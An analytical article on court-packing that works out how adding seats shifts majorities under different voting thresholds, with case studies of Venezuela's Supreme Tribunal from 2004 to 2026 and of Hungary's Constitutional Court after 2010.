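# Enlarging an institution's membership to outvote incumbent appointees

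## How adding seats changes who wins a vote

A court's election chamber has three judges, and the government can count on one of them. The legislature adds two seats, and the government fills both with allies. The government now has three votes of five, and the two judges who used to outvote its ally are still in office.

Constitutions set up many bodies, such as supreme courts, central bank councils and the councils that appoint judges, to decide independently of the government of the day. Their members usually serve for long fixed terms or for life. A government that keeps losing before such a body often has no lawful way to dismiss its members, but it may well have a lawful way to add more. This method works on any body that decides by counting votes, though the best-known cases involve courts. It is widely known as "court-packing", the American name for President Franklin Roosevelt's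 failed attempt in 1937 to add up to six justices to the US Supreme Court. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) lists attempted or completed enlargements in twelve countries. One of these enlargements gave Hugo Chávez a majority in the electoral chamber of Venezuela's supreme court.

An enlargement adds voting seats to an existing body while its sitting members, the incumbents, stay in office. The appointing authority is whoever chooses the people for the new seats, and may be different from whoever creates the seats. For example, a parliament may vote to add seats that a president then fills. Capture means gaining control of the decisions of a body that ought to be independent.

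The body's size, n, is its total number of voting seats, and its threshold, m, is the number of members who must agree before it can act. A fixed threshold is a set number of votes, such as five, that stays the same as the body grows. A proportional threshold is a share of all seats, such as two-thirds, so it rises as the body grows. A blocking group is a set of members large enough that the rest cannot reach the threshold on their own.

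Cryptographers use the same two letters, and the counting works the same way for keys as for judges. In an m-of-n key scheme, any m of n keyholders (people or bodies that each hold one key or key share) can together authorise an action, but fewer than m cannot. Some proposals would put the computing hardware behind advanced AI under such a scheme, though nobody had built one for that purpose as of April 2026.

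### How many seats it takes

Suppose L of the n incumbents are allies of the government and every new seat goes to another ally. After s new seats the body has n + s members, and L + s of them are allies. A simple majority means more than half:

L + s > (n + s) / 2

Doubling both sides and collecting terms gives

s > n − 2L.

If a government has L allies in a body of n members and the other n − L oppose it, it loses by n − 2L votes. To win, it has to add one seat more than that margin and fill the new seats with allies. In a body of nine with three allies, it loses six to three, so it needs four new seats, which give it seven of thirteen votes.

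Democrats in the US Congress have twice proposed such an enlargement, with bills to expand the Supreme Court from nine justices to thirteen. The office of Rep. Hank Johnson announced the second bill in a press release, *Rep. Johnson, Sen. Markey Announce Legislation to Expand Supreme Court* (2023). When each bill was introduced, Democratic presidents had appointed three of the nine justices. Good Morning America reported that the 2021 bill would have let President Biden choose the four new justices, but Axios, in *Democrats introduce legislation to expand Supreme Court to 13 justices* (2021), considered it unlikely to pass.

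Given the number of new appointments, the formula also gives the minimum number of incumbents who must already be on side, which is the smallest whole number above (n − s)/2. The table shows this minimum for the 2021 bill and for four enlargements that Kosař and Šipulová describe.

| Court | Members in office | New appointments | Incumbent allies needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Supreme Court, 1990 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
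| United States, Roosevelt's plan, 1937 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| United States, bill of 2021 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Russia, Constitutional Court, 1993–95 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Bolivia, Supreme Court, 1967 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

After enlarging Argentina's five-member court, President Carlos Menem needed the support of one incumbent for a majority, which Argentines came to call the "automatic Menemist majority". Bolivia's enlargement could only break a tie. In Russia, Boris Yeltsin raised the number of seats from fifteen to nineteen. Two of the old seats were also empty, so he had six to fill.

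A fixed threshold makes the government's task easier. Allies need only reach the number, so L + s ≥ m, or

s ≥ m − L.

If the nine-member body's rules require five votes rather than a majority, two new seats are enough. The allies then hold five of eleven seats and can act in the body's name despite being a minority, but so can the other six members. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reviewed a draft law on Ukraine's Constitutional Court and recommended setting minimum vote thresholds as a percentage of all the judges instead of a fixed number, according to the Kyiv Post's *Venice Commission urges appointment of Constitutional Court judges with foreigners’ help*.

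Now let the threshold be a share q of all seats. The condition becomes L + s ≥ q(n + s), and so

s ≥ (qn − L) / (1 − q).

If a vote needs a fraction q of all members to pass, each new ally adds one vote but also raises the threshold by q, so the gap closes by only 1 − q per seat. With nine members, three allies and a two-thirds rule, the allies are three votes short of the six they need. Each new seat closes the gap by a third of a vote, so the government needs nine new seats, for twelve votes out of eighteen. If the rule required a fixed six votes, three new seats would be enough. A three-quarters rule would require fifteen new seats, and a nine-tenths rule would require fifty-one, too many for any government to present as a routine administrative change.

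Under unanimity, q equals 1 and adding a seat does not narrow the gap. The condition reduces to L ≥ n, so the government wins only if every incumbent was already an ally, however many seats it adds. This holds if the rule requires the votes of all current members. If the drafters instead wrote "nine votes" because the body had nine members that year, a government with three allies can add six seats and win with nine votes of fifteen. The drawback of true unanimity is that any one member can block every decision.

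All of this assumes that the appointing authority gets what it wants from every appointee. If only a share a of the newcomers are allies, the simple-majority condition becomes s > (n − 2L)/(2a − 1). With one newcomer in four voting independently, the nine-member body needs eight new seats instead of four. If half the newcomers or more are independent, the government cannot gain a majority however many seats it adds. A rule that gives the opposition half of all appointments would therefore defeat an enlargement of any size.

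### Fewer seats to block than to win

Sometimes a government only needs to prevent a body from reaching a decision, such as a constitutional court's decision to strike down a statute. This can be far easier than getting the body to decide in the government's favor.

Take the nine members, three allies and two-thirds rule again. The threshold is six and there are six non-allies, so they can act if they all agree. Add one seat. Two-thirds of ten is 6.67, which means seven votes, and there are still only six non-allies. One seat has bought a veto where control would have cost nine. In general the allies can block once the non-allies fall short of the threshold, n − L < q(n + s), or

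s > (n − L)/q − n.

Kosař and Šipulová give the example of a government with five friendly judges out of thirteen that adds two more, giving it seven of fifteen. The friendly judges are still a minority, but Kosař and Šipulová count this as court-packing, partly because seven judges can block any decision that needs a supermajority. Whether the added seats create that power depends on the size of the supermajority. Under a three-fifths rule, the old court needed eight votes, which the eight other judges could supply on their own. The new court needs nine, so they now need a friendly judge to join them. Under a two-thirds rule, the old court already needed nine votes, so the five friendly judges could block decisions before any seats were added.

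Adding seats can't stop non-allies from reaching a fixed threshold. There are as many of them after the enlargement as before, so if they had the required number of votes then, they still have it. A fixed number therefore leaves a body easy to take over and hard to paralyse, while a high proportional threshold does roughly the opposite. Drafters who worry about only one of these dangers may choose a rule that exposes the body to the other.

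A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, acts as a second threshold. The 2021 bill set it at eight of the thirteen justices, according to Axios. Seven like-minded justices would have had a majority, but they could not have heard a case without at least one of the other six.

### What counts as court-packing

American writers mostly reserve the term "court-packing" for enlarging a court, or at least changing its size. Siegel (2022), in *The Trouble with Court-Packing*, defines it by both method and purpose, as changing the size of the Supreme Court in order to change its future decisions.

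Kosař and Šipulová define court-packing as any irregular, actively driven change in the composition of an existing court that "creates a new majority at the court or restricts the old one". Their definition has five elements, all of which must be present.

For Kosař and Šipulová, court-packing requires a change in the number of judges or in who they are. The change must be irregular, meaning that it departs from established constitutional norms, including unwritten conventions. Donald Trump's appointment of Brett Kavanaugh after Anthony Kennedy resigned shifted the majority, but it does not count because Trump used the ordinary procedure. Kosař and Šipulová admit that the irregularity requirement will cause trouble, because people disagree about what the conventions are. They give the hurried replacement of Ruth Bader Ginsburg with Amy Coney Barrett just before the 2020 election as a hard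 case.

Packing also requires someone to change the court's membership deliberately. Roosevelt lost the fight over his 1937 bill, then gained two seats in 1938–39 through deaths and soon had his majority, but this doesn't count as packing because it happened by luck. The court must also already exist, so a regime that sets up a new tribunal for its show trials, as communist Czechoslovakia did in 1948, isn't packing a court.

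The last element, the new or restricted majority, is the broadest. A court counts as packed regardless of intent, even if the new judges turn out to be independent. A majority in a single chamber can be enough if that chamber hears important cases, such as election disputes or the discipline of judges. Slow growth falls outside the definition. The EU's General Court grew from twenty-eight judges to fifty-four, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court from thirteen to thirty-three, but over years in which the politicians who might have benefited entered and left office. The Czech court's chief justice also had to consent.

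"Enlargement" is the more neutral term. It means only that the number of seats increased and the incumbents stayed. Kosař and Šipulová propose separate tests for whether anyone broke a norm and whether the result was legitimate.

### Why governments add members when they could remove them

Kosař and Šipulová sort the methods of court-packing into three strategies, which they had already set out in a 2020 article. Expanding adds judges to a court. Emptying reduces the number in office. A legislature can do this by abolishing seats, and a president can do it by declining to nominate judges, as the Czech president Václav Klaus did, leaving the Constitutional Court short-handed. Swapping replaces sitting judges without changing the court's size, and its techniques range from lowering the retirement age, through impeachment and attractive job offers elsewhere, to violence.

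On numbers alone, replacing opponents is more efficient than adding seats. A government that loses six to three on a court can win seven to six by adding four allies, or three to two by removing four opponents. It can win five to four by replacing two opponents with allies, because each replacement takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other.

Kosař and Šipulová call expansion the most common strategy, in democracies and non-democracies alike. That ranking looks more like a judgement than a count. Their table of examples, which they describe as illustrative, contains about twenty enlargements and about as many abusive dismissals, and abusive dismissal is only one of the eleven swapping techniques listed. They suggest, with a "perhaps", that expansion is common because it appears compatible with the rule of law, and this explanation is more convincing than the ranking.

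Adding seats appears easier to defend than removing judges because nobody loses a job. When Viktor Orbán's government cut the retirement age of Hungarian judges from seventy to sixty-two, it cleared 274 posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this breached EU law, but too late to keep the judges in place. A judge who keeps the office and salary but starts losing votes has much less to challenge in court. Shrinking a court is also harder to explain to the public than enlarging it, since fewer judges may mean a backlog of cases. Nearly all the reductions that Kosař and Šipulová found were reactions to an earlier enlargement.

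Courts also grow out of practical need, because law has become more complicated and top courts have needed specialised chambers and people to staff them. A government that wants votes can therefore justify new seats on administrative grounds. Roosevelt said the Supreme Court was inefficient, a claim the Court quickly rebutted. In 2021 Jerrold Nadler, a sponsor of the thirteen-seat bill, pointed out that the country now has thirteen federal judicial circuits and called thirteen justices for thirteen circuits "a sensible progression", in a statement quoted in the ABA Journal's *Democrats introduce bill to expand Supreme Court*. The administrative argument may be sound, but its merits don't affect who wins the votes afterwards.

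### Keeping the office and keeping the vote

A tenure rule guarantees that members stay in office until their terms end, but not that their votes will continue to decide outcomes. Kosař and Šipulová say that expansion leaves the mandates of sitting judges alone but "dilutes their influence". When nine seats become thirteen, one incumbent's share of the vote falls from 11 per cent to a little under 8. The share held by a bloc of six incumbents falls from 67 per cent to 46, so the bloc loses its majority.

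On the US Supreme Court, the justices' tenure is much better protected than the number of seats. The Constitution gives justices life tenure, with no retirement age, but Congress sets how many there are. It has changed the number seven times, by SCOTUSblog's count, and a 2021 bill to change it again was two sentences long.

Life tenure is entrenched but the number of seats is not. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Constitutionalism* explains why most theorists think constitutional limits need entrenchment. If a ruler may lift a restriction whenever she pleases, it is doubtful that the restriction binds her at all. If she must first persuade two-thirds of her subjects, it is easier to call it a limit. Changing life tenure would take an amendment to the US Constitution.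 According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, an amendment requires a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-fourths of the states.

After an enlargement, tenure also protects the new members who outvote the incumbents, even though it did not preserve the incumbents' majority. Kosař and Šipulová give this as one reason why packing is hard to undo. A new government that inherits a packed court cannot dismiss the newcomers, but it can wait for them to leave or add seats of its own.

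After the first enlargement the majority is seven to six, so the other side needs only two more seats to win eight to seven. If no seat ever fell vacant, each later round would also take two seats. Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated such a contest for the US Supreme Court in *The Endgame of Court-Packing*. They started with an immediate expansion by four and assumed that every later president who packs adds just enough seats for a simple majority. The median court had 23 members after 50 years and 39 after 100. These figures depend on the assumption that presidents retaliate, and with restraint, which a simulation cannot establish. The 2023 version of the paper, by Rozema, Epps and colleagues, found that a party starting in the minority would control the court for a meaningfully larger share of years if it began the cycle, and that the court would grow only modestly over the period that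 the politicians who start the packing are likely to care about.

The natural remedy is to entrench the number of seats along with judges' tenure, so that a government needs the same supermajority to add a judge as to remove one. This stops a government with an ordinary majority, but not one with the votes to amend the constitution, and somebody may be able to change the amending rule itself. Kosař and Šipulová (2020), in *How to Fight Court-Packing*, reviewed formal and informal safeguards and found that formal ones are rarely enough.

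## Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, 2004 to 2026

Under Venezuela's 1999 constitution, justices of the new Supreme Tribunal of Justice serve a single twelve-year term, and the National Assembly can remove one only by a two-thirds vote, after other officials have found a serious offence. In 2004 President Hugo Chávez's coalition had a slim majority in the assembly, short of two-thirds, but by the end of that year it had chosen seventeen of the tribunal's thirty-two members.

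### The recall signatures

The tribunal has six chambers, each of which decides its own cases. The electoral chamber hears election disputes, and the constitutional chamber hears challenges to laws. *The Courts*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2008 report on Venezuela, states that lawyers believed the tribunal's twenty justices were evenly split between allies and opponents of Chávez in early 2004. Opponents had a majority in the electoral chamber, and allies had one in the constitutional chamber. These labels rest on the justices' reputations, so any count based on them depends on the lawyers having been right.

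According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers about Venezuela's Court-Packing Law* (2004), an assembly with a majority of Chávez supporters had chosen all twenty justices, including Chávez's opponents, by a two-thirds vote, and only two of the twenty had sat on the old supreme court. Two cases made the split among the justices public. In one, in August 2002, a slim majority found too little evidence to open a criminal investigation of four generals accused of taking part in that April's failed coup against Chávez.

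The other case concerned a referendum on removing Chávez from office. In March 2004 the National Electoral Council threw out 876,017 of the 2,708,510 signatures that the opposition had collected, which left too few to force a vote. The electoral chamber ruled that the signatures were valid and that the referendum should go ahead. Two of its three regular members, Alberto Martini Urdaneta and Rafael Hernández Uzcátegui, signed the ruling, as did a substitute justice. A week later the constitutional chamber decided that it could review the ruling, and overturned it. The opposition had to start collecting signatures again.

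So the government had won this dispute before it changed the law, because its allies controlled another chamber. But a new petition could easily lead to more disputes, which the electoral chamber would also hear.

### Two more seats in every chamber

The assembly passed a new Organic Law of the Supreme Tribunal in May 2004, and Chávez signed it a day later. The law raised the number of justices from twenty to thirty-two by adding two seats to each of the six chambers. It also allowed a simple majority of the assembly to appoint a nominee on the fourth vote if the first three had failed to reach two-thirds. A coalition with a slim majority could therefore appoint justices on its own.

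All twenty incumbents had won a two-thirds vote, though Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether the constitution required one. Human Rights Watch accepted that appointment by simple majority might be lawful, but objected to a slim majority choosing twelve justices at once.

The electoral chamber had three members, two of them opponents. If the third was an ally, then by the seat formula a majority required more than 3 − 2 = 1 new seat. The law added two, the smallest number that would turn a two-to-one defeat into a three-to-two win. On the full tribunal, where allies held ten of twenty seats, one more ally would break the tie. Filling all twelve new seats with allies would give the bloc twenty-two of thirty-two, slightly over two-thirds.

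Supporters of the law said it would relieve overworked justices. In May 2004, Human Rights Watch asked four sitting justices and one former justice about this. According to its report that year, *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, all five agreed that only "two or three" chambers had trouble keeping up. The 2008 report lists two, the constitutional chamber and the political-administrative chamber, which hears claims against public bodies. Iván Rincón Urdaneta, the tribunal's president, said the only reason to add justices to the other chambers was to help with administrative tasks. His answer is the most telling of the five because lawyers considered him an ally of Chávez.

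The electoral chamber had the fewest cases. Human Rights Watch suggests this may be why the government insisted on enlarging every chamber, since adding two seats only to the least busy one would have been hard to explain. A government worried only about workload could have added justices to the two busy chambers or hired more clerks.

### Why the two-thirds rule did not stop the law

Venezuela's organic laws include those that set out how major state institutions work, and Article 203 of the constitution makes them harder to change than ordinary laws. Human Rights Watch argues that the assembly needed a two-thirds majority to modify the law on the tribunal and appears to have broken this rule by passing the bill with a simple majority. It also accuses the assembly's majority of changing the text after a vote and merging articles to avoid debating each one in full.

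The wording of Article 203 gives the government a defence. The article requires a two-thirds vote before the assembly can start debating an organic law, but it exempts laws that the constitution itself calls organic, as it does the law on the tribunal. On this reading a simple majority was enough. However, the article also requires a two-thirds vote to modify organic laws, and it doesn't repeat the exemption there. The government must therefore argue that the exemption also covers modifications, or that the 2004 law was a new law. The wording allows either reading. But extending the exemption to modifications would have an odd effect, because the laws on the country's highest institutions would then be easier to change than lesser organic laws.

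The tribunal itself had the power to decide challenges to the law. Several prominent jurists filed petitions soon after Chávez signed it, attacking the new removal powers among other provisions. The tribunal took three years to respond and then dismissed the petitions without ruling on their merits. It said the petitioners had lost interest because they had taken no procedural step for over a year. One justice who disagreed told Human Rights Watch that the petitioners had finished their submissions and were waiting for the tribunal to act.

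The tribunal also refused to recuse three justices whose seats the law had created. One of them, Luis Velázquez Alvaray, had been a principal sponsor of the law as a legislator. A two-thirds rule gives little protection against an enlargement if the new members help decide whether anyone broke the rule. Even the old members might not have enforced it, since Chávez's allies already had a majority in the constitutional chamber.

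### New seats and forced exits

The 2004 law also gave the assembly two ways to get rid of incumbents without a two-thirds vote. A simple majority could annul the appointment of a justice who had supplied false information when appointed, shown a "public attitude" that undermined the tribunal's prestige, or undermined the functioning of the judiciary. A justice would also be suspended if the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller unanimously found that he or she had committed a serious offence, and would stay suspended until the assembly voted on removal. The law required that vote to be called within ten days, but the assembly habitually ignored such deadlines, so a suspension could last indefinitely.

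In June 2004 the assembly annulled the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the 2002 ruling on the generals. It had first tried to do so in 2002, claiming that he had given false information about his qualifications, but the tribunal had blocked that attempt with a temporary injunction that was still in force in 2004. This time the constitutional chamber rejected his appeal. Martini and Hernández, the two justices behind the signatures ruling, retired that summer rather than face suspension, so all three justices had left before any of the new seats were filled.

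In December the coalition used a simple majority to fill the twelve new seats and five vacancies, including those three. It did not tell opposition legislators the nominees' names until the vote, according to Human Rights Watch. Just before the list became public, the pro-government legislator Pedro Carreño said that it contained "no one who will act against us".

The table separates the two methods. It takes the justices' reputations at face value and assumes that every appointee was an ally.

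| | Allies in the electoral chamber | Allies on the whole tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1 of 3 | 10 of 20 |
| Twelve new seats, nobody removed | 3 of 5 | 22 of 32 |
| Three opponents replaced, no new seats | 3 of 3 | 13 of 20 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 25 of 32 |

The last figure could be as high as twenty-seven if opponents had held the other two vacant seats. Either the enlargement or the removals alone would have been enough to win both the electoral chamber and the full tribunal, so the Venezuelan case can't show that the enlargement was necessary. The removals were also quicker than the enlargement.

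Replacing three justices could change the majority in at most three chambers. The enlargement had a wider reach because adding two allies to a three-member chamber gave the government a majority wherever it already had one vote. It also left incumbents with no dismissal to contest, which was how Arrieche had kept his seat for two years.

The assembly appointed thirty-two substitutes on the same day, bringing the day's appointments to forty-nine. Substitutes stand in for justices who are on leave or recused, and they had taken part in both rulings that angered the government. In 2002 they replaced two recused allies of Chávez, and in 2004 one signed the electoral chamber's decision. With its own list of substitutes, the government no longer had to worry about which justices were absent.

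The effects then spread to the lower courts, because a Judicial Commission of six justices appoints and dismisses their judges. As its president, Velázquez Alvaray oversaw the removal of about 400 judges. When he arrived, around 80 per cent of Venezuela's judges held provisional or temporary posts, so the commission could dismiss them summarily.

### How the enlarged tribunal ruled

Human Rights Watch found that the tribunal sometimes protected rights after 2004 but repeatedly failed to do so in the most politically sensitive cases. In 2005, for example, it ruled that the attorney general could not sue the newspaper *El Universal* over a critical editorial. But when the government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a television channel critical of Chávez, the tribunal had still not decided the channel's main claims more than a year after it went off the air. Yet it acted at once on a petition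 from RCTV's opponents and let a new state channel use RCTV's transmitters. Human Rights Watch chose these cases because they were prominent, so they don't show how the tribunal usually ruled.

*El TSJ al servicio de la revolución* ("The Supreme Tribunal in the service of the revolution"), a 2014 book by Antonio Canova and his co-authors, covers the three chambers that review the acts of public bodies. It classifies their rulings from 2005 to 2013 by type and outcome. The association that published the study summarised it for the UN Human Rights Committee in Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015).

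The clearest figures come from the political-administrative chamber. The table counts a partial win as a win.

| Type of request | Rulings | Won by the party asking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annul an administrative act | 1,197 | 118 | 10% |
| Damages from a public body | 363 | 89 | 25% |
| Interim order against a public body | 966 | 17 | 2% |
| Interim order sought by a public body against a private party | 100 | 99 | 99% |

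Only 9 per cent of 20,798 decisions in the constitutional chamber dealt with direct challenges to the acts of public authorities. The chamber upheld 7 per cent of these challenges at least in part, rejected 16 per cent on the merits, and disposed of the other 77 per cent without deciding the substance. Most of the annulment claims it heard concerned state and municipal rules rather than national ones. In nine years it never upheld a claim that the president had violated someone's constitutional rights.

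Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) summarized the study by Canova and his co-authors as showing that the tribunal had "never ruled against the government". The study's own figures contradict this. The constitutional chamber struck down parts of several national statutes, including provisions of the customs law, and upheld two challenges to presidential decrees. Canova and his co-authors claim more narrowly that the tribunal never obstructed a policy that mattered to the government. That is more plausible, but it depends on their judgement of which policies mattered.

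The study starts in 2005, so it has no baseline from before the enlargement. Claimants may have lost most of their cases against the state then too, and they lose many such cases in courts that nobody has packed. People with strong claims may also have stopped suing once they expected to lose, which would lower the success rate. The gap between 2 per cent and 99 per cent for interim orders is the hardest result to explain without bias, although public bodies made far fewer requests and may have chosen them more carefully. The enlargement, the removals and the new substitutes all came in the same year, so counts of later rulings cannot show which mattered most.

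The decision counts are some evidence on the workload argument. Caracas Chronicles gives a total of 45,474 decisions for the three chambers. Subtracting the other two chambers' decisions leaves about 1,900 for the electoral chamber, or around 200 a year. The political-administrative chamber issued about 2,500 a year, but the 2004 law had added two justices to both it and the electoral chamber.

*Courts between democracy and hybrid authoritarianism* (Sánchez Urribarri, 2011) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It describes a constitutional chamber that was briefly influential early in Chávez's presidency, until the intervention of 2004 politicised it further and reduced its role in policy. The study is a qualitative history of a single chamber, and Chávez's allies already had a majority there before the 2004 law, so a change of majority can't explain the decline. A likelier explanation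 is that the government's majority became more reliable, and that the justices had just seen what happened to colleagues who ruled against it.

Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri (2023), in *Court-packing and democratic decay*, compare Venezuela with Argentina under Carlos Menem. They call Menem's enlargement "policy-driven" because he wanted judicial support for market reforms. Argentina remained a democracy. They call Venezuela's "regime-driven" because it was part of an effort to replace the democratic system. Two cases chosen for their contrast can't establish how often each type occurs, but they suggest that an enlargement's wider effects depend heavily on what the government wants the votes for. Sanchez Urribarri (2018), in *High Courts and Autocratic Consolidation*, found that under Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, the tribunal blocked threats from the opposition and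 helped manage repression.

### Down to twenty and up again

In 2022 the number of justices returned to twenty. A government gives up little by cutting seats on a court that its allies firmly control. The cut fits Kosař and Šipulová's observation that reductions usually follow earlier enlargements, though in this case the movement that had enlarged the tribunal was still in power.

The number of justices rose again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The tribunal, which had endorsed his disputed re-election in 2024, ordered that Delcy Rodríguez be sworn in as acting president. On 12 May the National Assembly, led by her brother Jorge Rodríguez, voted unanimously to return the tribunal to thirty-two justices. As in 2004, each chamber gained two seats, which gave the constitutional chamber seven members and the others five each.

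The stated reasons were familiar too. Maduro's son, the legislator Nicolás Maduro Guerra, said more justices would "democratise" the courts and speed up cases, according to Swissinfo's *El Parlamento de Venezuela aprueba una reforma para aumentar los magistrados*. The lawyer Alí Daniels replied that Venezuela needed judges who would dare to rule against the executive, whatever their number.

This time the government had many seats to fill and no hostile majority to overcome. ABC Color's *El Parlamento de Venezuela abre convocatoria para postulaciones a magistrados del Supremo* (2026) reported that the assembly would choose twelve justices for the new seats and eight to replace those who had retired or resigned, while twelve incumbents stayed. The twenty appointees would form a majority of the thirty-two justices, and their terms could outlast the government. Infobae's *El Parlamento venezolano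 abrió el proceso para renovar magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026) explained that each justice needed the votes of two-thirds of the assembly, but the governing bloc held two-thirds without the opposition. Unlike Chávez's coalition in 2004, it therefore needed no special rule to avoid this requirement.

Before the government could complete these appointments, talks in August with part of the opposition, held under pressure from Washington, led to an agreement to restart the selection. Substitutes filled the gap in the meantime. Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) counted twelve of them in August, on a tribunal that still had twenty sitting members. Eight served in chambers for which the assembly had not named them, and the tribunal's leadership had ignored the legal order for calling up substitutes.

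On 1 September the assembly passed a second reform, which appeared in the official gazette dated 15 September and enlarged the committee that makes the first selection of candidates. Últimas Noticias' *Asamblea Nacional sanciona Reforma Parcial de la Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo* reported that the committee would grow from twenty-one members to twenty-three. The number of legislators would stay at eleven, while civil society members would increase from ten to twelve. Under the seat formula, a group with ten of twenty-one votes needs two more seats for a majority, the same number as for the electoral chamber in 2004. The reform gave civil society those two seats, which took the majority away from the legislators.

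It is less clear whether they took it away from the government. Eight of the eleven legislators belong to the governing side, according to Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección*. The government would therefore need four of the twelve civil-society members for a majority. One of the twelve is a regional coordinator of Foro Penal, which monitors political prisoners. But the legislature helped choose all twelve, because a commission of the same eleven legislators ran the selection.

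The committee's power is also limited. An independent committee could keep weak or partisan candidates off the shortlist, but the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller then narrow the list further, and the assembly makes the final choice. The governing majority had appointed a new attorney general and a new ombudsman earlier in the year.

Some of the tribunal's existing members may get through the selection process. Infobae's *La mayoría de jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* (2026) reported that at least sixteen of the twenty had applied, including the tribunal's president, Caryslia Rodríguez. Eleven non-governmental organisations asked the committee to publish criteria for judging applicants' political ties and warned that resigning from a party after applying did not prove independence.

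The original timetable set the appointments for 11 December. By the end of November, a committee member did not expect to hand over the shortlist until around 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, the assembly had not appointed anyone under the new procedure, which covers all thirty-two seats.

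## Hungary's Constitutional Court since 2010

Hungary's Constitutional Court can annul acts of parliament that conflict with the constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally the Christian Democrats (KDNP) won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Their coalition could meet every two-thirds requirement with its own votes, whereas Chávez's coalition in Venezuela had needed a way to avoid one. Orbán's coalition changed how parliament nominates the court's judges, then the number of judges, and then how long they serve.

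### Who could nominate a judge

The Hungarian parliament elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote. Until 2010, a candidate first needed the support of a nominating committee with one member from each parliamentary group, so government and opposition had to agree on every name. A constitutional amendment of June 2010 allocated committee seats in proportion to each group's share of parliament. The governing parties then had a majority on the committee as well as two-thirds of parliament, and could choose judges without opposition votes.

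This account of the rules comes from *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's “One-Party Elected” Constitutional Court Judges*, a 2015 study that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote with the Eötvös Károly Institute and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. The three organisations call everyone chosen under the new rule a "one-party" judge. The label refers to how the judges were chosen rather than how they voted, and it is slightly inexact because the opposition party Jobbik also supported two of them, Béla Pokol and Imre Juhász.

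After the amendment, the opposition groups kept their places on the committee but lost their power to block, as incumbent judges do when a court is enlarged.

### From eleven judges to fifteen

Parliament wrote the enlargement into two constitutions, which is why accounts date it differently. The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. Parliament adopted it on 18 April 2011 with the votes of the ruling coalition, to take effect on 1 January 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Hungary*. The government brought the increase forward by amending the old constitution. In June 2011 parliament elected five judges, who took office on 1 September. Four filled the new seats and the fifth filled an ordinary vacancy.

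The best administrative argument for more judges was that a new procedure let individuals bring constitutional complaints, which could have added many cases. But the same reform also reduced the court's work. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *New Rules on the Constitutional Court* (2012), members of the public could no longer challenge a law that did not affect them personally, and the new act on the court closed almost all of its roughly 1,600 pending cases. The workload argument is also less convincing because the new judges arrived four months before the new constitution took effect, rather than after the caseload had grown.

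The Venice Commission reviewed the new constitution in June 2011. It welcomed the individual complaint and did not object to fifteen judges as such, but it was concerned by the haste in amending a constitution that parliament had just replaced, and by the combination of the new seats with other changes. Parliament would now elect the court's president, whom the judges had previously chosen from among themselves. A November 2010 amendment had also barred the court from reviewing budget and tax laws except on a short list of grounds, such as the right to life and human dignity. The Commission feared that the new provisions together might further undermine the court's authority.

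Gergely Gulyás, a Fidesz member of parliament, responded that most of the Commission's opinion was positive. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2011) and two other organisations rejected that reading. It was reasonable on the number of judges alone, since the Commission objected to the timing and to the rest of the package.

### One majority for every threshold

Changing the number of judges on Hungary's Constitutional Court required a constitutional amendment, a safeguard that the US Supreme Court lacks. But amending the constitution took a two-thirds vote of parliament, the same majority needed to elect a judge, so any coalition that could fill new seats could also create them. No second chamber, referendum or group of regional legislatures had to approve the amendment.

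The same majority could also reverse the court's rulings by amending the constitution. In 2012 and early 2013 the court struck down a law that made rough sleeping an offence, a narrow definition of the family, and a rule that religious communities needed a vote of parliament to become recognised churches. The Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, passed in spring 2013, put all three policies into the constitution in some form. It also voided the court's case law from before 2012 and barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

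So the government could win any dispute without friendly judges, but it needed two-thirds of parliament each time it overrode a ruling. A court that upheld its laws would make those override votes unnecessary, and friendly judges would remain in office if the coalition later lost its supermajority.

Two further changes kept the new judges in office longer. From January 2012 a judge's term was twelve years instead of nine, and in December 2013 parliament abolished the rule that judges leave at seventy. Fidesz removed the age limit so that five judges elected after 2010 could stay, according to 444's *Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza* (2026). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) dates this change to 2012, but the 2015 study gives December 2013, and 444 also gives 2013.

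The act on the court also allowed a judge whose term had ended to stay in office until parliament elected a successor. Since electing a judge takes a two-thirds vote, any party with more than a third of the seats could keep a friendly judge in place by refusing to vote for a replacement.

### How much time the seats saved

The table tracks the one-party judges from 2010 to 2014. The last column shows the hypothetical case in which the court stayed at eleven seats, with the same nomination rule, departures and speed in filling vacancies.

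| Date | Change | One-party judges | With eleven seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | None yet | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Mid-2010 | István Stumpf and Mihály Bihari join | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| 1 September 2011 | Five judges join, four of them in new seats | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| 25 February 2013 | László Salamon succeeds Bihari | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| 3 April 2013 | Imre Juhász succeeds András Holló | 8 of 15 | 4 of 11 |
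| September–November 2014 | Three judges replace three older ones | 11 of 15 | 7 of 11 |

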